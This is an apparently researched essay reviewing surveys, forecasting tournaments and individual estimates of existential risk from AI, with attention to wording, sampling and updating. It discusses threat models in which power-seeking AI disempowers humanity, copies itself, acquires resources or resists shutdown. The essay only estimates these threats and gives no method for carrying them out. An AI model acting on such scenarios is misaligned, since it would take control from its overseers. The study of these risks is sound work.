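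Participants' median estimate was 10% for AI killing at least a million people, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for everyone. For an engineered pandemic, the medians were 30%, 10% and 2%. Participants apparently expected that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, which fits a sudden takeover better than a slow failure. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". For example, they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

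The 2020 survey asked about any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten. The organisers also asked how high the risk would be if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality did nothing further about AI safety and governance. These three overlapping movements supply much of the field's money and staff. With no further work from them, the median estimate rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. So a specialist's estimate of total risk allows for the work she expects others to do. If naming a threat model leads people to work on the problem, her estimate may not rise, even if she finds the threat convincing.

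Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran the 2021 survey. His first question compared the expected future with one in which civilisation makes an enormous effort on technical safety, such as ten thousand researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years. The question therefore measures only the risk that such research could remove. His second question is closer to the total risk from misaligned AI, though it leaves out deliberate misuse.

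Respondents' comments in *Existential risk from AI survey results* show how much their answers depended on interpretation. One person gave 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, because they considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient. Another answered 50% to the second question but said that a narrower reading would lower the figure to about 15%. The difference of roughly 35 points between this respondent's two readings of the same question is larger than the gap between the 2020 and 2026 medians.

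In 2026, respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans no longer existed in their current form. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%.

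### Two surveys nine months apart

The 2020 and 2021 surveys roughly show how much two specialist surveys can differ when opinion has had little time to change. Both went to staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, but the 2021 medians were two and three times as high as the 2020 median. The 2020 figure should have been the higher one because its question included war and misuse, as one of that survey's organisers remarked when the 2021 results came out.

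The results also surprised Aird (2020), who had collected published estimates of existential risk in a database. When Bensinger invited forecasts of the results in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, Aird expected a median of 6% on the first question. The actual median was 20%, among the highest of the roughly fifteen estimates he compared it with.

Chance could account for part of the gap. If answers in both surveys varied as much as they did in 2026, when the standard deviation was 24 percentage points, the means of two random samples of these sizes from the same population would differ by less than about nine points 95% of the time. The mean for Bensinger's first question was seven points above the 2020 mean, which is within that range, but the mean for his second was 17 points above it.

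The organisers and other readers discussed several further explanations, including the surveys' wording. The 2020 survey used the term "existential catastrophe", while Bensinger asked whether the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been". The 2020 organiser thought that the two phrases meant nearly the same thing but that Bensinger's sounded more likely. He also suspected that some of his own respondents had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the definition. Readers also disagreed about how much loss counted as "drastically less". Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, whereas others thought that most of it had to be lost. The threshold matters little to people who expect a failure with advanced AI to destroy almost everything of value, but it could matter a great deal to those who expect partial losses.

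Bensinger pointed to the answer format. His own survey let people write any number, but the 2020 survey offered 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which he thought made low answers look normal. This may have had some effect, but the middle option was 20%, so if unsure respondents had simply chosen options near the middle, the median should have been nearer 20% than 10%. The low numbers also came first, although Bensinger doubted that the order mattered much.

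The organiser was more concerned about his own influence. He had started the survey after a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which he criticised an analysis for giving a low probability to one class of AI catastrophe. Respondents who had followed the debate knew his view, and might have used it as a starting point or wanted to please him. Those who gave their names also knew that he would see their answers, although he removed the names before publishing the data. In 2020, respondents may have felt the opposite pressure. One participant recalled feeling odd about giving 65% to things that he expected many respected colleagues to put at 10%. He gave his true figures anyway, but others may have lowered theirs.

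The samples differed too. Bensinger included staff at OpenAI and DeepMind and people who had recently left OpenAI, whereas the 2020 organisers included many smaller groups and looked for people who had taken time to form their own views about the risk. MIRI staff, who gave much higher estimates than others, made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021 and one of 43 in 2020. However, the 2021 respondents who named another employer still had a median of 26% on the second question, so MIRI's larger presence can't fully explain the difference.

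Some opinions may really have changed. In March 2021, the researcher Andrew Critch published an account of a "production web", in which automated companies trade with one another until they use up resources that people need to survive. At least one of Bensinger's respondents mentioned this scenario in a comment. But that person's answers were 10% and 5%, and a single essay is unlikely to have doubled or tripled the median estimate among specialists who already knew of many such scenarios.

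Aird and the 2020 organiser both came to favour a combination of small effects. This seems right, since no single explanation fits both the size and the direction of the gap. One pair of surveys gives only a rough idea of how large such gaps usually are, but it shows that the wording of a question and the choice of respondents can double or triple the median. If a new threat model led every specialist to raise their estimate from 10% to 12%, a comparison between two surveys of this kind could not detect the change.

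### Bensinger's 2017 prediction

In September 2017, after private discussions with researchers inside and outside MIRI, Bensinger wrote that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% that researchers would fail to solve one or more technical safety problems and that this would cause a permanent and drastic loss of value. He repeated the prediction in the 2021 debate. Rohin Shah doubted that it had been true even in 2017 and challenged him to bet on it, and the survey grew out of that exchange.

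The first survey question was close to the 2017 claim. Among respondents who said they worked at one of the five organisations and did technical or strategy research, 11 of 19 (58%) gave a probability above 10%. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) did. Bensinger thought the shortfall at least partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also that it cast doubt on his original claim and that he should have hedged the claim more.

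The second reading has better support. Nobody surveyed these researchers in 2017, so the 80% is one person's impression rather than a baseline. The 58% also depends on whether answers of exactly 10% count. At least two of the 19 respondents gave that answer, so if the prediction had said "10% or more", the result would have been at least 13 of 19, or 68%. If 80% had been correct, a random sample of 19 would include 11 or fewer people with estimates above 10% only about 2% of the time, so the prediction was probably too high for 2021, but that doesn't show that concern had fallen.

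### From 10% to 25%

The 2026 median was two and a half times the 2020 median, but the 2020 and 2021 surveys differed by at least as much. The direction of the trend also depends on the starting point. If the comparison starts with Bensinger's second question, the median fell from 30% to 25%, even though new threat models were named in the meantime.

The 2026 question's 2100 deadline should have lowered its figure, since limiting the period to 50 years halved the median in 2020. But the 2026 question also included catastrophes from any cause, which should have raised the figure. One respondent attributed most of their probability to effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Nobody has measured how large these opposing effects are, so the 2026 figure can't be converted into a 2020 one.

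The 5% estimate from 2008 is an even poorer starting point, because it covers only extinction and comes from experts on a wide range of global catastrophes, not on AI in particular. The surveys also aren't fully independent. Aird warns that many people who give such estimates have seen other people's estimates and talked with those people at length. If several surveys showed a rise, that could be partly because people adopted their colleagues' numbers.

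There are few data from between 2021 and 2026. The 2022 survey by Rethink Priorities, with 107 replies from 229 invitations, is larger than any of the specialist surveys in the table, but its public announcement contains no estimates of the risk. The results are in a shared folder, and readers must follow a policy on sharing them. Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company, polled its own staff in April 2023 and received 23 replies. Its questions on extinction and disempowerment used almost the same wording as ESPAI's, which makes it easier to compare specialists with machine-learning researchers, but the staff of one company can't represent the whole field.

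### Concern about human takeover in 2026

The 2026 survey is better evidence of specialists' priorities than of how their estimates had changed. Respondents rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025) by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

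Davidson and colleagues had published their paper on AI-enabled coups ten months earlier, so the result may reflect growing attention to that threat model. But the organisers did not ask how likely a human takeover was. One respondent had mainly considered which problems were most neglected, and another thought politicians and the public would find this threat easier to understand.

The 25% estimate of total risk might not reflect greater concern about human takeover. One respondent took "human disempowerment" to mean that humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. On that reading, a permanent human dictatorship might not count as disempowerment.

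Jan Kulveit, lead author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, criticised the survey in the discussion below the results. He thought the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, which he estimated at perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had then recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, several of which argued for more work on human takeover, and later presented the answers as the views of the field's leaders. He also found the question about resources ambiguous, because some people might have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem meant less for another, while others might have wanted every budget to grow.

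One of the organisers accepted that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, and that some had read the agenda and memos before answering. He thought the effect was real but smaller than Kulveit suggested. The organisers highlighted certain memos only at first and then ranked them by attendees' votes, and memos about the risks from aligned AI did well in the voting. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions beforehand, and he believed that many had completed the survey before reading any memos, though he didn't have full data on this. If the organisers recorded when each answer arrived, they could compare answers given before and after the memos became available. A large difference would support Kulveit's explanation.

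## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Unlike any of the specialist surveys, three Forecasting Research Institute projects have put the same question to the same people more than once: the XPT in 2022, a smaller debate between worried and sceptical forecasters in 2023, and LEAP since 2025. In the first two, participants spent weeks or months reading one another's arguments between forecasts, so the results show how far estimates move when people hear about many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

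### The 2022 tournament

The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Only about 30 were AI experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, calls the experts a convenience sample because they were the people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

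The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning in writing throughout.

A bonus paid in 2100 would give forecasters little incentive, so the organisers offered other rewards. They set money aside to pay for accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. On the long-run questions, they paid participants for correctly predicting superforecasters' and experts' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The institute had tested this method on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public. Those asked to predict superforecasters'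 answers were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. However, the main XPT results are participants' own beliefs about the risks, which they gave separately and without a reward for accuracy.

Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the final medians for AI:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
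| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

This tournament defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and defined extinction to include any fall in the population to below 5,000. Neither definition covers a future in which people lose control of their societies but stay alive, so gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups would count only if they led to mass death. A participant in 2022 could have thought either development very likely and still have answered 0%.

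### Four months of argument

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 entirely because the experts lowered their estimate, as the superforecasters' smaller drop moved them slightly further away. The experts' final median was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

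Karger doesn't put much weight on the change. It is statistically significant only if every forecast counts as independent, but teammates had been influencing one another for months. He adds that news may have reassured the experts, because AI safety was getting more attention at the time. The organisers had no comparison group that forecast twice without discussion in between, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the news.

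Many participants also quit. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. This probably didn't change whose forecasts were counted, since the final medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters and so apparently include the last answers of people who had left. But those answers could no longer change, which may have made opinion look more stable than it was. Karger accepts that this is a serious problem for measuring changes in belief, though he suspects that the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much.

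Discussion did not always reduce disagreement within a group. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of participants' forecast dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters during the tournament but rose by 35% among experts.

Both medians fell, and the direction of the change matters more here than its size. The teams' written summaries list many ways AI could kill everyone, including engineered diseases, nanobots, attacks on supply chains, and AI systems that fight one another for resources with humans caught in between. If hearing about more paths automatically raised people's estimates, as the experiments on unpacking might suggest, both medians should have risen. Participants also heard counterarguments, for example that an AI system would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote places, and the experts must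 have known many of the scenarios already. Still, the result is evidence against a simple rule that each additional scenario adds to total risk.

Participants blamed the format for some of the stubbornness. One recalled debating a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another thought strong team identities had made people defend their side. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, saw some excellent exchanges and some unproductive ones. In one recurring exchange, an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster would reply that these were only one philosopher's opinion.

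Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have been looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They find the lack of movement in forecasts harder to explain if participants were carefully weighing evidence. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate does suggest bias, but the difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far surpasses humans would sincerely forecast this way.

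A list of rare events, including deaths by lightning, changed estimates far more than any argument did. The XPT's organisers showed it to members of the public in a side survey, which also bears on ESPAI's figures. Seeing the list lowered the public's median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 from 2% to one in 30 million. Some people simply chose the lowest number on the list, as the organisers discovered when they removed that number. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. An employee expected a smaller effect on both groups, but even a 6,000-fold drop, a hundredth of the public's, would be far larger than any change that four months of debate produced.

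### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many XPT participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months was probably too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute partly tested this in its next project, an "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023 in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

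The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and questioned outside specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

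| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median, concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Median, sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Lack of exposure to opposing arguments is a poor explanation for the sceptics' low estimates, because their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points after eighty hours with the best advocates the organisers could find. The concerned group's estimates changed more, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. The organisers had also chosen people who strongly disagreed, and people without a settled view might have changed their estimates more.

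The definition of existential catastrophe was again narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship with a healthy economy would not qualify. When the organisers asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

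The two groups also reasoned differently, which affects how they would respond to a new threat model. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Like the forecaster in the discussion of Mahtani's examples who relied on a general argument, they would have little reason to raise their estimates when someone named another path to catastrophe. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. They would probably discount a new scenario supported only by an argument. So the publication of an essay such as "What failure looks like" might not change either group's estimates.

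Readers disagreed about how much the sceptics' resistance counts against the arguments. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, while those who expect continuity can point to the past. Another replied that this was probably right, but that if a complicated argument fails to persuade clever people with a good forecasting record, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. Both points seem fair. The first explains why the concerned group argued as it did, but doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable.

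### Finding out what would change people's minds

The 22 participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. For each candidate event C, a participant gave its probability and said what her estimate of a catastrophe U would be if C happened and if it didn't. Her answers should satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

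Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is her current estimate (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). If it were higher or lower, she should already have changed her estimate. She can still expect to learn something from the outcome, and the "value of information" of a question measures how much.

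One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' median risk estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so it added 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 percentage points to the change a typical sceptic expected in her estimate. A negative answer would have reassured the concerned group. The question was expected to close 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents.

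The sceptics' other leading cruxes were lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research and whether a long war would break out between major powers. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's effects on the economy in the next few years. For people like the sceptics, then, the video-game experiment that accompanied the idea of goal misgeneralization was the right type of evidence, although a demonstration in a toy setting is very different from a dangerous system that resists shutdown.

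Each group also rated its own peers' changes of mind by 2030 as highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a respected colleague's change of mind signals new information, and less because people want to conform. Either way, a threat model could change the estimates of people who had never read about it. A study that compared readers with non-readers would then understate the threat model's effect.

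In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a more systematic way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction by AI before 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift that estimate considerably. Some events depended on earlier ones, forming the tree's branches. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters rated how much they would learn from each.

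They compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The baseline was low, however, and even the best question provided only 6.3% of the information that a perfect answer would. The exact multiple is also uncertain because there were only eight raters, who made many of their forecasts very quickly.

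The second-ranked question was whether AI systems will cause what the researchers call administrative disempowerment in some country by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of citizens from voting in a national election. This could happen without any deaths, yet the superforecasters would have taken it as a warning of extinction. A forecaster who came to expect such a loss of power, perhaps after reading about gradual disempowerment, might therefore raise her estimate even on a question that counts only deaths.

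Both methods rely on people knowing how they would react, and Karger says he has seen no good data on whether they do. The answers due in 2030 will make it possible to check. Even if people do know, a person can state P(U | C) only if someone can describe C to her. She can say how she would respond to an AI system that resists shutdown, but not to a threat that nobody has thought of.

### Short-run accuracy

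By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general.

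The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-run risk. These results don't settle whose risk estimates deserve more trust, because most of the questions had nothing to do with AI catastrophe and the four AI benchmarks are too few to rank people by. But they do remove one argument for preferring the superforecasters' low figures, which was that their better record on short-term questions should carry over.

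The check used forecasts from 2022, so it can't show whether the superforecasters became more worried after AI progressed faster than they expected. Finding out would require repeated questions of the type LEAP can ask.

### LEAP

LEAP's experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel gets new questions roughly every month. Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers with those from Wave 1, in the summer of 2025.

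Panel members estimated the size of AI's impact by 2040 by dividing their probability among the levels of Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Altogether, 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both waves.

| Same people in both waves | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
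|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean level | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters, mean level | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public, mean level | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because these are the same people, a change in membership can't explain the rise. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one. If individual changes follow a roughly normal distribution, those percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, so a matched panel of 264 people could distinguish an average change of a little over 0.1 levels from chance.

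The measure that shifted does not estimate risk, though, because an AI that cured most diseases would score as high on it as one that ruined the world. In the same wave, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. None of the six threat models first appeared in those nine months, so the result is most useful as a measure of how much opinions about AI drift when no new threat model has been named.

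Panel members estimated catastrophic risk in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe almost exactly as in the XPT, but asked for separate estimates for different scenarios. The median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

These figures are not directly comparable with the XPT experts' 12%, so a lower number, even one that assumes rapid progress, doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The XPT figure covers every possible speed of progress, weighted by how likely each participant thought it was. Calculating an equivalent total for a LEAP member requires her own probabilities for the scenarios. Suppose she gives 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid, and considers only those two scenarios. Her overall estimate is 4.4%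 if she thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and 7.6% if she thinks it has a 70% chance.

LEAP's question about which scenario will come true can't fill the gap, because its answers are forecasts of a vote. The average expert predicted that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect some of her colleagues to vote for "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress and had to correct this, according to a reader in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

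The forecasters also differ. The XPT's 12% comes from about 30 AI experts who had volunteered for a tournament about existential risk, while LEAP's figure comes from a panel recruited to forecast AI in general. One would expect a lower figure from that change alone. The institute's summary of Wave 9 doesn't compare the results with the XPT's, and it lists the benefits of AI as the next topic. If the institute later asks the same members the catastrophe question again, as it did with the question on impact, Wave 9 will serve as a baseline for any threat model named after June 2026, but not for gradual disempowerment or AI-enabled coups, which were named more than a year earlier.

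Public forecasting platforms could in principle supply a more continuous record. Hadshar quotes figures from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction. Both are several times lower than many specialists' estimates but higher than the XPT superforecasters'. A commenter on the XPT announcement noted that Samotsvety, a small group with an excellent forecasting record, was also more worried than the average superforecaster. Single readings like these don't show change over time. People join and leave an open platform whenever they like, so even with a dated series, ruling out a composition effect would require the individual forecasts.

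## Public estimates by named individuals

When one person publicly estimates the same risk on two dates, any change can't come from a difference in who was asked, and the person may also explain it. Few people have done this. Many well-known estimates were made only once, and a second estimate often covers a different event or deadline. The best-documented exception is Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who put one kind of AI risk at about 5% in 2021 and had more than doubled that estimate by the following year.

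### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. He divides the argument that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. In 2023, the company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. Their median estimates appear beside his figures.

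| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
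| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) estimates the risk at 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking systems that cause a catastrophe without satisfying every premise, for example because someone built them out of curiosity. In the discussion under the report, a reader observed that ten of its eleven mechanisms by which an AI system might gain power would also work for a small group of people with obedient AI. This was the idea behind AI-enabled coups, four years before Davidson and colleagues published on it. However convincing Carlsmith found the comment, it gave him no reason to change his estimate, because his definition of the risk excludes catastrophes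 in which AI gives the wrong humans too much power.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy also asked researchers for reviews, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gave answers that implied 0.4%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure was much too low.

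After the first three premises, the superforecasters' combined probability was twice Carlsmith's, but they gave much lower probabilities than he did to the remaining three. The fifth premise alone made an eightfold difference, because they doubted that a trillion-dollar accident would grow into a permanent loss of control. Carlsmith also saw a large gap between the two, since $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but he thought a world that had let things go that far would be in serious trouble. Part of the disagreement is about values or definitions, because the median superforecaster gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe.

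These differences affect how each side should respond to a new threat model. Learned optimization and goal misgeneralization mainly support the third premise. If Carlsmith became certain of that premise and changed nothing else, his total would rise from 5% to 13%. The same change would raise the total from the superforecasters' medians from 0.2% to 0.4%. For a larger increase, they would need an explanation of how a costly failure becomes irreversible.

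The superforecasters' overall figure was 1%, five times the product of their median answers. This can happen because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Two reviewers reported a similar gap in their own estimates. Garfinkel had expected his answers to multiply to something closer to a couple of percent and was surprised that they came to only 0.4%. Daniel Kokotajlo said his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his answers.

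Multiplying the probabilities of several premises can produce too low an estimate, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, or may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get more than 53% from six of them. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, replies that low products may also be correct, because catastrophe does require several things to go wrong. A forecaster in the 2021 discussion pointed out the opposite error of listing several paths to an outcome, finding each fairly plausible, and concluding that the outcome must be likely. Five independent paths at 10% each give a total of only 41%, so listing threat models could distort an estimate as much as multiplying premises.

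### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises. He explained the change a year later, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). Soon after releasing the report, he had noticed what 5% implied. He had given a 65% chance that people would be able to build these systems by 2070, so the chance that humanity would avoid this kind of catastrophe even then was

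1 − 5.1% / 65% ≈ 92%.

He did not expect to feel that safe when he was actually facing a machine better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

He doesn't attribute the change in his estimate to any new threat model, including goal misgeneralization, although the first paper on it came out between his two estimates. He remembers overhearing a conversation in 2018 about "optimization daemons", an older name for the same family of ideas. His report had already cited both of the 2019 threat models.

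Expecting advanced AI sooner can't explain the whole rise either. Even if he had become certain of the first premise and left the others unchanged, his total would have reached only 7.9%. Only the third or fifth of the six premises could have raised the total above 10% by itself, and either would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. He published only the new total, so readers can't tell whether one of those premises rose that much, several premises changed a little, or he stopped multiplying and judged the risk as a whole.

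Carlsmith asks whether he had received enough evidence to justify doubling his estimate. As with the cruxes, a person's possible future credences should average out to her present one. If her credence is now *p*, and *q* is the chance that it will one day be at least *x* times as high, then *q* × *xp* can't be more than *p*, so

q ≤ 1/x.

He should therefore have thought in 2021 that his estimate was less than 50% likely to more than double. He allows that strong evidence may have arrived since, but is inclined to say that he was simply wrong. The limit, like Bayes' rule, doesn't apply to awareness growth, so a large rise alone doesn't show whether the earlier estimate was wrong, strong evidence arrived, or a new danger was recognised.

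Smaller rises can be predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If the river is safe, you will see a sign marking it as safe after one mile. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is probable but not certain can expect to become a little more worried as it gets closer, even without hearing of a new way for it to go wrong.

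Carlsmith's explanation does not rule out other influences. In the 2021 discussion, Rob Bensinger objected that 95% confidence in avoiding such a disaster was far too high, an objection that resembles the reason Carlsmith later gave. Carlsmith also warned in the report that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it. He said in 2021 that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever was on his mind, so asking him on a different day could have produced much of the same rise.

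### Other people who changed their estimates

Few others have both published a change and said what caused it.

| Who | Event | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% (April 2021) to above 10% (May 2022) | The old figure implied too little danger if such systems were built |
| Liam Robins | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2.76% (June 2025) to 17.42% (a year later) | Partly new probabilities for some of 11 listed claims |
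| Carl Feynman | "P(doom)" | Down, by an unstated amount | A public statement against building superintelligence |

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, considered 11 claims someone might make to argue that AI won't cause a catastrophe. In his follow-up, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he recalls that these gave him an "inside view" of about 37.5%, which seemed far too high, so he reduced it to allow for biases and for factors his model left out. He gives the reduced figure as 3.38%, slightly different from the 2.76% in the original title. The reduction to 3.38% cut the odds by a factor of about 17. With the same reduction a year later, his inside view would have had to rise from 37.5% to 78% to produce 17.42%. A much smaller change in how much he distrusted his own model would have had the same effect. He used the same list of claims both times, so a new threat model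 could have affected his inside view only by changing his answer to an existing claim.

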